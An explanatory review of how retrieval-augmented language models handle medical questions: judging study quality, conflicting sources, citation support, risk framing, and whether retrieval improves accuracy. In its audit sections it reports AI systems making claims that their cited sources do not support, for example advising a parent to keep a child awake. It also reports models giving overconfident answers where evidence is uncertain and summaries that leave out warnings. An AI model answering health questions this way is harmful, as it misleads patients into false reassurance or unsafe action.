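When studies conflict, doctors normally give a large randomised trial more weight than several small studies without a control group. To do the same, a model has to recognise a study's design, judge how well the researchers carried it out, and let that judgement affect its answer.

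Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models on the 284 questions in MedEvidence. The models had the same studies as the Cochrane reviewers, so they didn't need to search. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusions 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 60%. Models did better when Cochrane had rated the evidence as more certain. They did worst when the right answer was that the effect was uncertain, and tended to give a definite answer instead. Asking them to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence did not remove these weaknesses.

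Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all of the studies agreed with the review's conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. They take this as a sign that models can't discount weak studies. But they counted a study as agreeing only if DeepSeek V3 reached the right answer from that study alone. A low score is therefore unsurprising on the questions where no study agreed, because DeepSeek V3 had already got them wrong from each study alone. For about two-thirds of the articles, the models also had only the abstract to judge from.

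Models are poor at stating the strength of evidence when given only a claim. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence behind short medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. The typical model that gave usable answers was right 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal representations was right 47% of the time, but it relied mostly on wording and did not work on new topics or grading systems.

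It is hard to judge the quality of a trial from a single sentence of its report, because the sentence gives little information about how the researchers ran the trial. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, found that models had a moderate ability to reason about evidence quality when given the relevant context. A system should therefore give the model the study's methods as well as its conclusion.

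A model can find the right detail and still misjudge it. In an example from *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), a model had to pick out the sentence that bore on a study's risk of bias and rate the risk. It correctly chose the sentence saying the study was open-label, meaning that patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment. But it rated the risk high, while the experts rated it low in that context. Knowing the treatment can easily affect how patients rate their pain, for instance, but is much less likely to affect a count of deaths. A model that applies a checklist without considering the outcome being measured may reject sound trials.

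Models may use the type of publisher as a shortcut for judging whether a claim is credible. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people and places, each with a made-up source. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. The shortcut is reasonable for facts such as a fictional person's birthday, but it can mislead in medicine, where a government website may summarise a weak study and a little-known journal may publish a strong one.

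Having software attach the study type, size and date to each passage would be safer, and databases such as PubMed already record much of this information. The labels would make the studies easier to compare, but the model would still have to weigh the studies correctly.

### Reporting a disagreement or declining to answer

When good sources disagree, a model can report the disagreement instead of choosing a side. *ConflictScore* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how answers handle contradictory documents, cites a finding that 25% of general questions brought up contradictory evidence even when the question was unambiguous. It also cites evidence that leading models often ignore such conflicts and give overconfident answers.

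A useful report of a disagreement explains why the sources differ. If an old label and a new one give different doses, the model should give the current dose and perhaps mention the change, because the new label replaces the old one. If two trials differ because one enrolled only people over 70, a patient needs to know which group they belong to. Writing that "studies are mixed" would be misleading in the first example and unhelpful in the second. Han and colleagues suggest having a system summarise the conflict before the model answers, but they haven't tested it.

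A model can also abstain, or decline to answer. Whether it should abstain depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

Few models abstain on their own when they should. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to conflicts that had no stated sources, and so no basis for a choice. Qwen2.5 32B gave that option an average probability of 59%, while OLMo-2 7B gave it 0.2%.

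A developer could instead have the system abstain whenever the model's confidence is low, but false documents can make a model confidently wrong. In Han and colleagues' tests with only a false page, the most confident quarter of answers was about 2 points less accurate than the full set. They then trained a detector to predict confident mistakes from the model's confidence and the content of the question and page. Using both the detector's prediction and the model's confidence to choose roughly the same share of answers raised accuracy by an average of 33 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 30% to 64%, so more than a third of the kept answers were still wrong.

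The detector would probably do worse in real use. Han and colleagues trained it separately for each condition, using labelled examples in which the only page was false, but in practice no one would know in advance that the page was false. The 920 cases also come from only 81 questions, so the detector may have learned which questions the models tend to get wrong.

Abstaining too often can also do harm. A patient who gets no answer about a drug interaction may take both drugs anyway or turn to a less reliable source. If a model declined to answer whenever two pages disagreed, anyone could block a correct answer about vaccines by publishing a false page that the search would find.

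## Accurate sentences that mislead, and citations that do not support them

A model can find good pages, weigh them correctly and still mislead the user by how it words the answer. The most obvious fault is a claim that the cited page doesn't support. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's AI Overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

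A model can also repeat a true claim without the conditions that make it true. For example, the normal range for a liver enzyme may be correct for adult men at one laboratory but wrong for a woman or a child tested elsewhere, so an answer that gives only the numbers will mislead some readers.

Another fault is giving a risk without its base rate, which is how common the outcome is to begin with. "This drug doubles your risk of a blood clot" may be accurate, but the reader can't tell whether to worry. Wong and colleagues found that this omission is common for the complications of medical procedures.

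Finally, a model can state weak evidence as settled. Suppose a trial of 40 people finds that a supplement didn't reduce knee pain, its main outcome, but slightly reduced morning stiffness. If the abstract concludes that the supplement is "effective for knee symptoms", a model may write that it relieves arthritis. Researchers call it "spin" when a paper presents a disappointing result favourably, as this abstract does. Most published reports of unfavourable antidepressant trials contained spin, so a model that summarises abstracts will probably encounter it often. Models can also overstate results themselves, as they did in Polzak and colleagues' tests when the evidence was uncertain.

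A reader who checks the citations will notice that the cited source does not support the advice about keeping the child awake. But they will find the claim about the knee supplement in the cited abstract, and might trust it more as a result.

### Turning a relative risk into absolute numbers

A relative risk, RR, is the risk with a treatment divided by the risk without it. If *p* is the risk without the treatment, then:

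- risk with the treatment = *p* × RR
- extra risk = *p* × (RR − 1)
- number of people treated for each extra case = 1 / extra risk

A hypothetical drug doubles the risk of a blood clot over a year (RR = 2). The table shows how this changes the risk for two people with different base rates.

| | Healthy 25-year-old | Patient after major surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the drug | 2 in 10,000 | 200 in 10,000 |
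| Risk with the drug | 4 in 10,000 | 400 in 10,000 |
| Extra risk | 2 in 10,000 | 200 in 10,000 |
| People treated per extra clot | 5,000 | 50 |

"Doubles your risk" is equally true for both, but the 25-year-old might reasonably take the drug and the surgical patient might not. (The example assumes that the relative risk is the same in both groups, which trials don't always find.)

A model can also bias an answer by mixing the two formats. Suppose another drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 2% to 1% and raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 2%. In 1,000 people, it prevents ten strokes and causes ten serious bleeds. An answer could accurately say that the drug halves the risk of stroke and adds one percentage point to the risk of serious bleeding, or that it doubles the risk of serious bleeding and takes one percentage point off the risk of stroke. A model that regularly gave benefits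 in relative terms and harms in percentage points would have a directional bias that checking for false statements would not reveal.

### The Guardian's investigation of AI Overviews

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews had given people misleading health advice. The newspaper ran health searches and showed the summaries to charities and medical experts, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this advice "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave patients too unwell to have treatment. Another summary listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind objected to summaries about psychosis and eating disorders,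 and thought some of them could lead people to avoid seeking help.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews are factual and helpful. In Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, it defended the pancreatic cancer summary more fully. Google said that the summary cited reputable sources, including Johns Hopkins University, and went into detail about different types of fatty food, and that the right advice on fat depends on the patient. But if the advice suits only some patients, a summary that opens with "avoid high-fat foods" will mislead the others unless it states just as prominently which patients the advice is for.

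The dispute about liver tests was mostly about missing context. Someone who searched for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" got a list of numbers that did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Vanessa Hebditch of the charity British Liver Trust explained in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* that a liver function test is a collection of different blood tests, so the numbers might not apply to the reader's test. Google's AI summaries also left out that a person with serious liver disease can have normal results. This is probably the most dangerous omission, because a patient who feels reassured may skip a follow-up appointment.

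Google removed the summaries for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced summaries, and Google said it was reviewing those too. Removing summaries one search at a time will always miss some wordings.

Google also said that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. This doesn't answer the charity's complaint, though it is a good reply to a charge of inventing facts. Even if every number in the list were correct for some laboratory, the summary could still give false reassurance.

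Google has said that AI Overviews will tell people when to seek expert advice or verify the information. In February, a follow-up Guardian report by Gregory, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found no such disclaimer where users first see medical advice. MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn argued that disclaimers interrupt people's automatic trust and prompt them to read more critically. They may, but a general warning about mistakes would not show a patient with normal liver results which fact was missing.

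Larger samples suggest that AI Overviews handle emergencies much better than routine questions. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* found medical safeguards in only 11% of the baby care and pregnancy summaries it examined. In Agnoli and colleagues' study of 413 questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9% of the summaries referred the user with appropriate urgency. Many questions about babies don't need a warning, and the two samples come from different years, so the gap between these figures overstates how much better AI Overviews handle emergencies.

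### What selected cases show about frequency

The Guardian's examples show that misleading summaries reached the public, and experts explained how each one could do harm. The examples can't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the summaries that were fine. According to the British Liver Trust (2026), several health organisations had spent months collecting examples, and the Trust had spotted the liver problem in early 2025. People who search for errors and keep the ones they find will end up with many examples whether the error rate is 1% or 20%. The Guardian also found that repeating a search could produce a different summary from different sources, so one screenshot doesn't give the error rate even for a single query.

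The British Liver Trust also cites a survey of members of the Patient Information Forum, a UK body for organisations that produce health information. Of those who responded, 49% had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their topic in AI Overviews. This is a share of respondents who had ever seen a problem, not a share of summaries. If a proportion *e* of summaries contain an error and someone reads *n* of them, the chance of seeing at least one error is

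1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

assuming that the errors are independent. With an error rate of 1%, a person would have a 49% chance after reading about 67 summaries. With an error rate of 10%, six or seven would be enough. The survey fits either rate.

Google's phrase "vast majority" is no more precise. It could describe 95% or 99.9% accuracy, and 95% would mean 50 times as many errors. To estimate an error rate, researchers have to choose the searches before seeing the answers and then judge every answer. In November 2026, 115 UK health organisations asked the government for a framework that would, among other things, monitor how AI-generated health information affects patient safety (Patient Information Forum, *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*). Routine monitoring of that kind could supply the missing rates.

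### How often citations support the claims

Xu and colleagues chose their searches in advance and found that 11% of claims were unsupported. They had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split 7,491 summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of every page its summary cited. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, at least one page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Human reviewers agreed with the model's verdict on 98 of 100 claims.

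The true rate may be lower because the software didn't read social media posts or videos. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

Health had the lowest share of unsupported claims of the 19 subjects, at about 5.2%. But that figure comes from only 74 summaries, all for searches that were trending on Google in March and April 2026. Patients' ordinary questions are often longer and more personal.

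Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result with health questions. They sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with physicians' grading criteria, and checked the summaries with a classifier called HallOumi. It judged that the cited pages supported only 47.1% of the statements it could score. When two people checked 100 statements by hand, they found that HallOumi was too strict. It had accepted 51 of the 67 statements they considered supported (76.1%) and 3 of the 33 they considered unsupported (9.1%). If *x* is the true share of supported statements, the classifier should accept

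0.761*x* + 0.091(1 − *x*)

of them. Setting this equal to 0.471 gives *x* = 0.567, so about 43% of the statements lacked support. With such a small hand-checked sample, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 55%.

Even the low end of that range is far above Xu's figure for health. The two studies measured different things, though.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
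| Searches | Trending, all subjects | Realistic health questions |
| Unit checked | One factual claim | One paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages compared | All pages the summary cited | Only those attached to the statement |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 43.3% |

If a claim about aspirin links to one page but its evidence is on another page cited two lines below, Xu counts the claim as supported and Agnoli doesn't. Xu's method is better for finding out whether the model made something up, while Agnoli's is closer to the experience of a patient who clicks the link beside a sentence. The harder questions probably also contributed, since support fell slightly as the questions became more complex.

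In Agnoli's sample, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a link, and 9.4% of the summaries cited no sources. For questions the researchers classed as high-risk, the share of summaries without sources rose to 17.6%. Much of the increase came from long questions. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the summaries cited no sources for 7.5% of high-risk questions, compared with 4.3% of low-risk ones.

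*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit of chatbots, introduced SourceCheckup, a tool that writes medical questions, collects models' answers and compares each statement with its sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, nearly half of responses lacked full support, compared with about 30% of individual statements. The rate is higher for responses because one unsupported statement fails the whole response. Similarly, in Xu's data, 89% of claims had support, but only 42% of summaries had support for every claim.

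GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer models don't necessarily cite better. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an audit of answers to general questions by Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi. AI Overviews became more accurate when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi's strict classifier may exaggerate both figures, but its strictness alone wouldn't explain the rise.

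One possible reason is that the model writes much of the answer from what it learned in training and adds links that look suitable. Agnoli and colleagues found some signs of this. Summaries without citations earned 40.4% of the physicians' points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. To test this explanation, a researcher would need to compare the same model's answers with and without search.

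### What checking each sentence can and can't catch

A developer can run this kind of audit on every answer before the user sees it. Software splits the answer into sentences, a second model estimates whether the cited page supports each one, and the system deletes or rewrites those that fail. This should work fairly well against invented instructions, and HallOumi flagged the advice to keep the child awake.

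However, a system that deleted everything HallOumi rejected among the 100 hand-checked statements would have removed 16 of the 67 supported statements, along with 30 of the 33 unsupported ones. Some of the deleted sentences could be important warnings. For example, if a model correctly adds from its training, without citing a source, that a child who keeps vomiting after a head injury needs urgent care, a strict checker will delete the warning.

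Splitting an answer into claims can also lose information. Xu's software rarely distorted a claim, but in a sample of 100 summaries it missed about one in six facts, so nobody checked them. It also counted a claim as supported when the source backed it only in broader terms, as happened with 4.4% of claims. In medicine, that rule could let through an overstatement, such as a promise that exercise will relieve back pain within six weeks when the source says only that it helps many people.

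Spin is even harder to detect, because the checker compares the answer with the source and the exaggeration is already in the source. To catch it, the checker would need the trial's full results or its registered plan, which would show that the main outcome was pain, not stiffness.

A sentence-level check misses omissions because it starts from the sentences in the answer. It measures

support = supported claims / claims in the answer

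while a patient also depends on

completeness = necessary points in the answer / all necessary points

Suppose a summary lists five liver enzymes with their ranges, and all five match the cited page. Its support is 5/5, but it omits three points that a good answer may need: ranges differ between laboratories, they vary by age and sex, and normal results don't rule out serious disease. Deleting or rewriting any of the five lines would not add these points.

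Agnoli's results show this is a large problem in practice. Using the physicians' criteria, GPT-4.1 gave the summaries 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and false or harmful statements for the other 11%. The share of a summary's statements that were supported was unrelated to its combined score for accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01). The physicians wrote their criteria for chatbot answers somewhat longer than an AI Overview, which may have lowered the summaries' scores. But longer summaries scored only slightly better, so length is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

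General checks for errors also missed specific dangers. When the grader looked for any factually incorrect information, 93.4% of the summaries passed. For 2,065 questions, physicians had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the summaries answering those questions, 22.2% contained at least one such claim. The figure was 28% even among summaries that had passed the general check.

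To find an omission, a checker needs a list of what the answer should contain. HealthBench has a median of 12 criteria per question, and physicians can't write a new set for every live search. Developers could write reusable lists instead. Any answer that gives a risk would need a base rate and a time period. Any that gives a test range would need the group it applies to and a note on what a normal result doesn't rule out.

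Software could also run the comparison in reverse, checking whether the answer includes the warnings on the cited pages. This would have caught the missing warning about liver disease if one of the cited pages contained it. But a drug label may have a hundred warnings, and an answer that repeated them all would bury the two that matter to the patient.

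## Whether retrieval improves medical answers overall

Retrieval can introduce errors at every step from the query to the citation. A model that never searches also makes errors, because its training data lacks the newest guidelines and it may invent references. Researchers measure the net effect of retrieval by giving the same model the same questions with and without retrieved passages.

A 2025 meta-analysis in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* pooled comparisons of models with and without retrieval on clinical tasks and found an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). If the outcome is a right answer, the odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right has odds of 70/30, or 2.33. Multiplying those odds by 1.35 gives 3.15, or about 76 right answers.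 The same odds ratio would raise a score of 50 to 57 and a score of 90 to 92.

That average may be too favourable. Some of these studies, such as Almanac's, come from teams that tested their own systems. These teams can pick documents that suit their test questions, and they have less reason to publish if their system fails to beat the plain model. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that retrieval raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy from 52% to 66% on 488 of its questions, but warns that its team knew what the questions would ask and could add text tailored to answer them.

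### Why weaker models tend to gain more

Early tests showed large gains. Amugongo and colleagues describe a 2024 test with five sets of multiple-choice questions, in which retrieval raised GPT-3.5's average score from 60.7% to 71.6% and GPT-4's from 73.4% to 80.0%. The improvement was clear on two of the five sets and smaller on the others. Later papers often cite an improvement of "up to 18%" from this work, which matches GPT-3.5's relative gain. Its absolute gain was about 11 percentage points.

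*A multi-agent approach to neurological clinical reasoning* reports the accuracy of several models on neurology questions, in percent.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 90.9 | 92.2 |
| Meditron 70B | 52.9 | 41.2 |

A little arithmetic explains why strong models often gain less. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly on its own, and retrieval corrects a share *g* of its wrong answers but spoils a share *h* of its right ones. The change in accuracy is

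(1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *h*

If retrieval corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers (*g*) and spoils 5% of its right ones (*h*), a model that starts at 55% accuracy gains about 6 points, while one that starts at 92% loses 3. The break-even accuracy is *g*/(*g* + *h*), or 80% here. Retrieval probably spoils a smaller share of a strong model's right answers than of a weak one's, which would raise the strong model's break-even point.

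Weaker models don't always gain more from retrieval. GPT-4o gained more than the weaker Llama 3.3, and Meditron, a model with extra medical training, started with a low score and still lost almost 12 points. A weak model has many errors to correct, but it may also be unable to use the retrieved passages.

Results in other specialties are similar. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* reports that nine of 14 models improved significantly with retrieval, but the most accurate, DeepSeek R1, gained only about 1 point. In rheumatology, *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance* reports that small models benefited most consistently. But the best diagnostic score was 72 with retrieval and 71 without it, so choosing a different model would have helped almost as much as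 adding retrieval.

### Forty set-ups on one exam

Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, compared 40 set-ups on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, using medical textbooks as the search collection. Med42, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, answered 55.5% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 60.5% with the best set-up, which rewrote each question in textbook language, searched by vector, and used a second model to rerank the results. Picking the best of many set-ups on the same questions slightly exaggerates the gain, but plain vector search also reached 58% to 59%.

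However, Med42 scored 59.7% with no documents at all when Sultana and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. The best retrieval set-up scored 60.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain, and a simpler one scored 57.1%. Retrieval was still faster, with the best set-up answering all the questions in 14 minutes, compared with 53 for step-by-step reasoning. But many current models reason step by step anyway, so the comparison with step-by-step reasoning is the better guide to what retrieval would add to them.

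The way retrieval was set up could cancel its benefit. When Sultana and colleagues cut the textbooks into pieces of fixed length, ignoring sections and sentences, the models did about as well as without retrieval. With Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, four of the 16 retrieval set-ups did worse than no retrieval, and none of those four reranked the search results.

### Search engines, models and the two combined

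Exam questions are unlike most of what patients ask. In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) used 150 yes-or-no questions from the TREC health misinformation tracks, such as whether a treatment helps with an illness. They collected the top 20 results from Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, and had GPT-3 judge whether each page answered yes, no or neither.

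Between 50% and 70% of the search results gave the right answer. Most of the others gave no answer, and 80% to 90% of the pages that did answer were right. Language models without search were right about 80% of the time. They did better than simulated users who skipped pages without an answer. But the models' accuracy depended on the prompt and the questions, and GPT-4 fell to 68% on the 2021 questions even with the prompt that usually worked best.

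Fernández-Pichel and colleagues then gave five models a passage from one of Google's top five results. On the 2020 questions, all about COVID-19, four of the five did worse with the prompt that gave no context, but they generally did better on the other two sets. The table shows the clearest effects for each model.

| Model | Effect of adding a passage |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | From 36% to over 70% on the 2021 questions with one prompt |
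| ChatGPT | Significant difference on the 2021 questions with both prompts |
| GPT-4 | Significant difference on the 2021 questions with one prompt |
| Llama 3 | Significant difference on the 2022 questions with one prompt |
| MedLlama 3 | Significant difference on the 2022 questions with both prompts |

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Five models, three sets of questions, five passages and two prompts gave 150 comparisons. About seven or eight of these would reach significance by chance alone, and the paper lists seven. The list leaves out the jump by text-davinci-002, which is too large to be chance, but that model was the oldest and weakest of the five. The abstract says that retrieval can "significantly enhance" smaller models, while the results section calls the findings on retrieval "still inconclusive".

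The models almost always answered correctly when all three passages they received gave the right answer, but their accuracy fell sharply when all three were wrong, especially on the 2020 and 2021 questions.

### Eighteen experts and 80,502 judgements

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* provides the most detailed evidence that retrieval can do harm. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about answers to 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, both now old models, answered every question twice, once without retrieval and once with 16 passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines and medical textbooks.

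Each question had a list of points that a good answer must include. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least part of one of these points. They found 22% of the passages relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages were relevant. Together, the passages covered a third of the necessary points. The retriever did worse on exam questions than on patients' questions (15% against 28%), probably because exam questions describe a patient in detail and the search matches those details.

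The experts next checked which passages the models cited:

- precision = relevant passages cited / all retrieved passages cited
- recall = relevant passages cited / all relevant passages retrieved

GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question, so its precision was 41%. Its recall was 49%. Llama's precision was 43% and its recall was 27%. Llama also took 38% of its references from its own training instead of the passages, and the researchers could not verify about three-quarters of these.

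With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of necessary points in the answers fell by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama. GPT-4o's 6-point drop is a net change of only 12 answers, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual, so these results are better evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did serious harm.

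Some of the errors are easy to trace. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the retriever found pages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models correctly described the length of the illness without retrieval, but with retrieval they described the length of the flu season.

The next table shows the percentage of necessary points that the answers included, depending on what the search had found.

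| Necessary points | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama alone | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a passage the model cited | 68.2 | 71.7 | 50.5 | 56.9 |
| In a passage it did not cite | 65.3 | 60.6 | 57.2 | 56.0 |
| In none of the passages | 64.2 | 62.1 | 51.3 | 44.8 |

The first row is probably too favourable to retrieval, since a model is more likely to cite a passage when it has just made the same point. The last row doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the search. When the search missed a point, Llama often left it out, even though it had included it when answering without passages.

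### Filtering the evidence

If most passages are irrelevant, one remedy is evidence filtering, which means removing them before the model answers. The same researchers first asked the two models to judge which passages were relevant, without any training for the task. GPT-4o kept only 32% of the relevant passages. They then trained Llama on 3,200 of the experts' labels. This filter kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant. At those rates, a typical set of 16 passages with 3.5 relevant ones would shrink to about four, of which two or three would be relevant.

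Filtering can't help if the search found nothing useful, so the researchers combined it with query reformulation. The model first answers the question from its training, and the system uses that answer as a new query. On MedQA, this raised the share of passages the filter rated relevant from 13% to 32%. However, a wrong first answer could bring up passages that support it.

The table shows Llama's accuracy on five sets of questions, with 32 passages retrieved for each question.

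| Question set | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Filtering and reformulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 63.6 | 74.0 |
| MMLU | 73.8 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0 | 64.2 | 63.1 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 18.0 | 21.8 |

Plain retrieval with 32 passages produced 9.2 of the 12 points gained on MedMCQA (from 52.8% to 64.8%), though the abstract presents the whole gain as a benefit of the two remedies. MedQA is better evidence for the remedies, because plain retrieval lowered the score there and the combined method raised it well above the starting point. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, the two hardest sets for it. It did not improve on the other three, where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

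A filter can also use metadata, the labels that come with documents. *Korean Medical Consultation With Open-Weight Large Language Models* reports that plain retrieval did not significantly improve the answers of any of five models, and two scored lower with it. When the system also filtered documents by metadata, four of the five improved significantly, but the largest, Gemma 3 27B, did not.

### When relevant passages don't help

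Better filtering helps only if a model uses good evidence once it has it. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a broader comparison of five open-weight models on ten sets of medical questions, with four retrieval methods and four collections. Two collections were expert sources (PubMed abstracts and textbooks) and two were public question sites (Yahoo Answers and HealthCareMagic). The models received the top five documents. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

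| Model | No retrieval | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.6 |

Retrieval lowered accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report small overall gains from retrieval, typically within 1 to 2 points, but on these questions Mistral's accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points. Retrieving from Yahoo Answers worked about as well as retrieving from PubMed, which is hard to explain if the models were getting much useful information from the documents.

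The main score for the seven sets of open questions was ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. The largest average gain from retrieval was 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. Most of it came from one set, BioASQ, where retrieving PubMed abstracts raised Llama 8B's score from 21.7 to 27.4. Experts had written the BioASQ questions from PubMed literature, so the abstracts were likely to contain the answers. ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of medical accuracy, since an answer with the wrong dose can share nearly all its words with the right one.

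In a further test, Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose 100 research questions for which a language model judged that every retrieval method had found enough information to answer. They then mixed 20 unrelated documents into the results. The figures are for BM25. Random guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%.

| Model | No documents | Relevant results | With 20 unrelated documents |
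|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 58 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 66 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38 | 35 | 25 |

The two Llama models gained a lot from relevant results and the two Qwen models gained nothing, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Every model did worse with the unrelated documents added than with no documents. Added to the usual five results, the twenty unrelated documents made up 80% of the input. That is close to the share in the experts' study, where 78% of the passages were irrelevant, although many of those were at least on a related subject. The experiment's 100 questions are too few to rank the models, but the Llama models' losses of 28 and 40 points are too large to put down to chance.

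### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the starting scores. Llama 3.1 8B got 52.8% on MedMCQA without retrieval in the experts' study and 80.8% in Nourbakhsh's. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain this 28-point gap, since the studies' different samples of questions are unlikely to produce one that large. A model that starts at 81% has far fewer wrong answers for retrieval to correct, so the two studies could reach opposite conclusions even if retrieval worked equally well in both.

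Retrieval also seems to help most when the collection contains the answers, as PubMed does for BioASQ questions and the guideline sites on Masanneck's allowlist do for the neurology questions. A general collection may have nothing on a patient's exact problem.

Retrieval also has little room to improve answers to exam questions. These questions mostly test settled knowledge, which appears many times in a model's training data, and the hard part is often working out which disease fits the symptoms. Retrieval can also add little on questions about guidelines. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* found no significant gain from retrieval on questions about preventing a heart infection. The guideline behind those questions dates from 2021, so its advice was probably in the models' training data.

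Finally, "retrieval" covers very different systems. One system may add five raw abstracts to a prompt, while another rewrites the query, reranks 150 candidates and keeps six. Most of the comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, but they also have more knowledge from training, so it is hard to predict whether retrieval would help them more or less than it helped older models.

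### Questions that need retrieval

The case for retrieval is strongest when the answer has changed since training. The experts' study cites an evaluation in which six leading models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs. A model cannot use reasoning alone to determine a dose that was set after its training ended. In Walters's tests of changed facts, models that opened and cited a current page rarely gave an outdated answer.

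Retrieval also helps when a question depends on a particular document, such as a drug label, a hospital's own protocol or one country's guideline. A model may know the usual treatment for oral cancer but not what the German guideline recommends. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared the same models with and without that guideline, and they scored higher with it.

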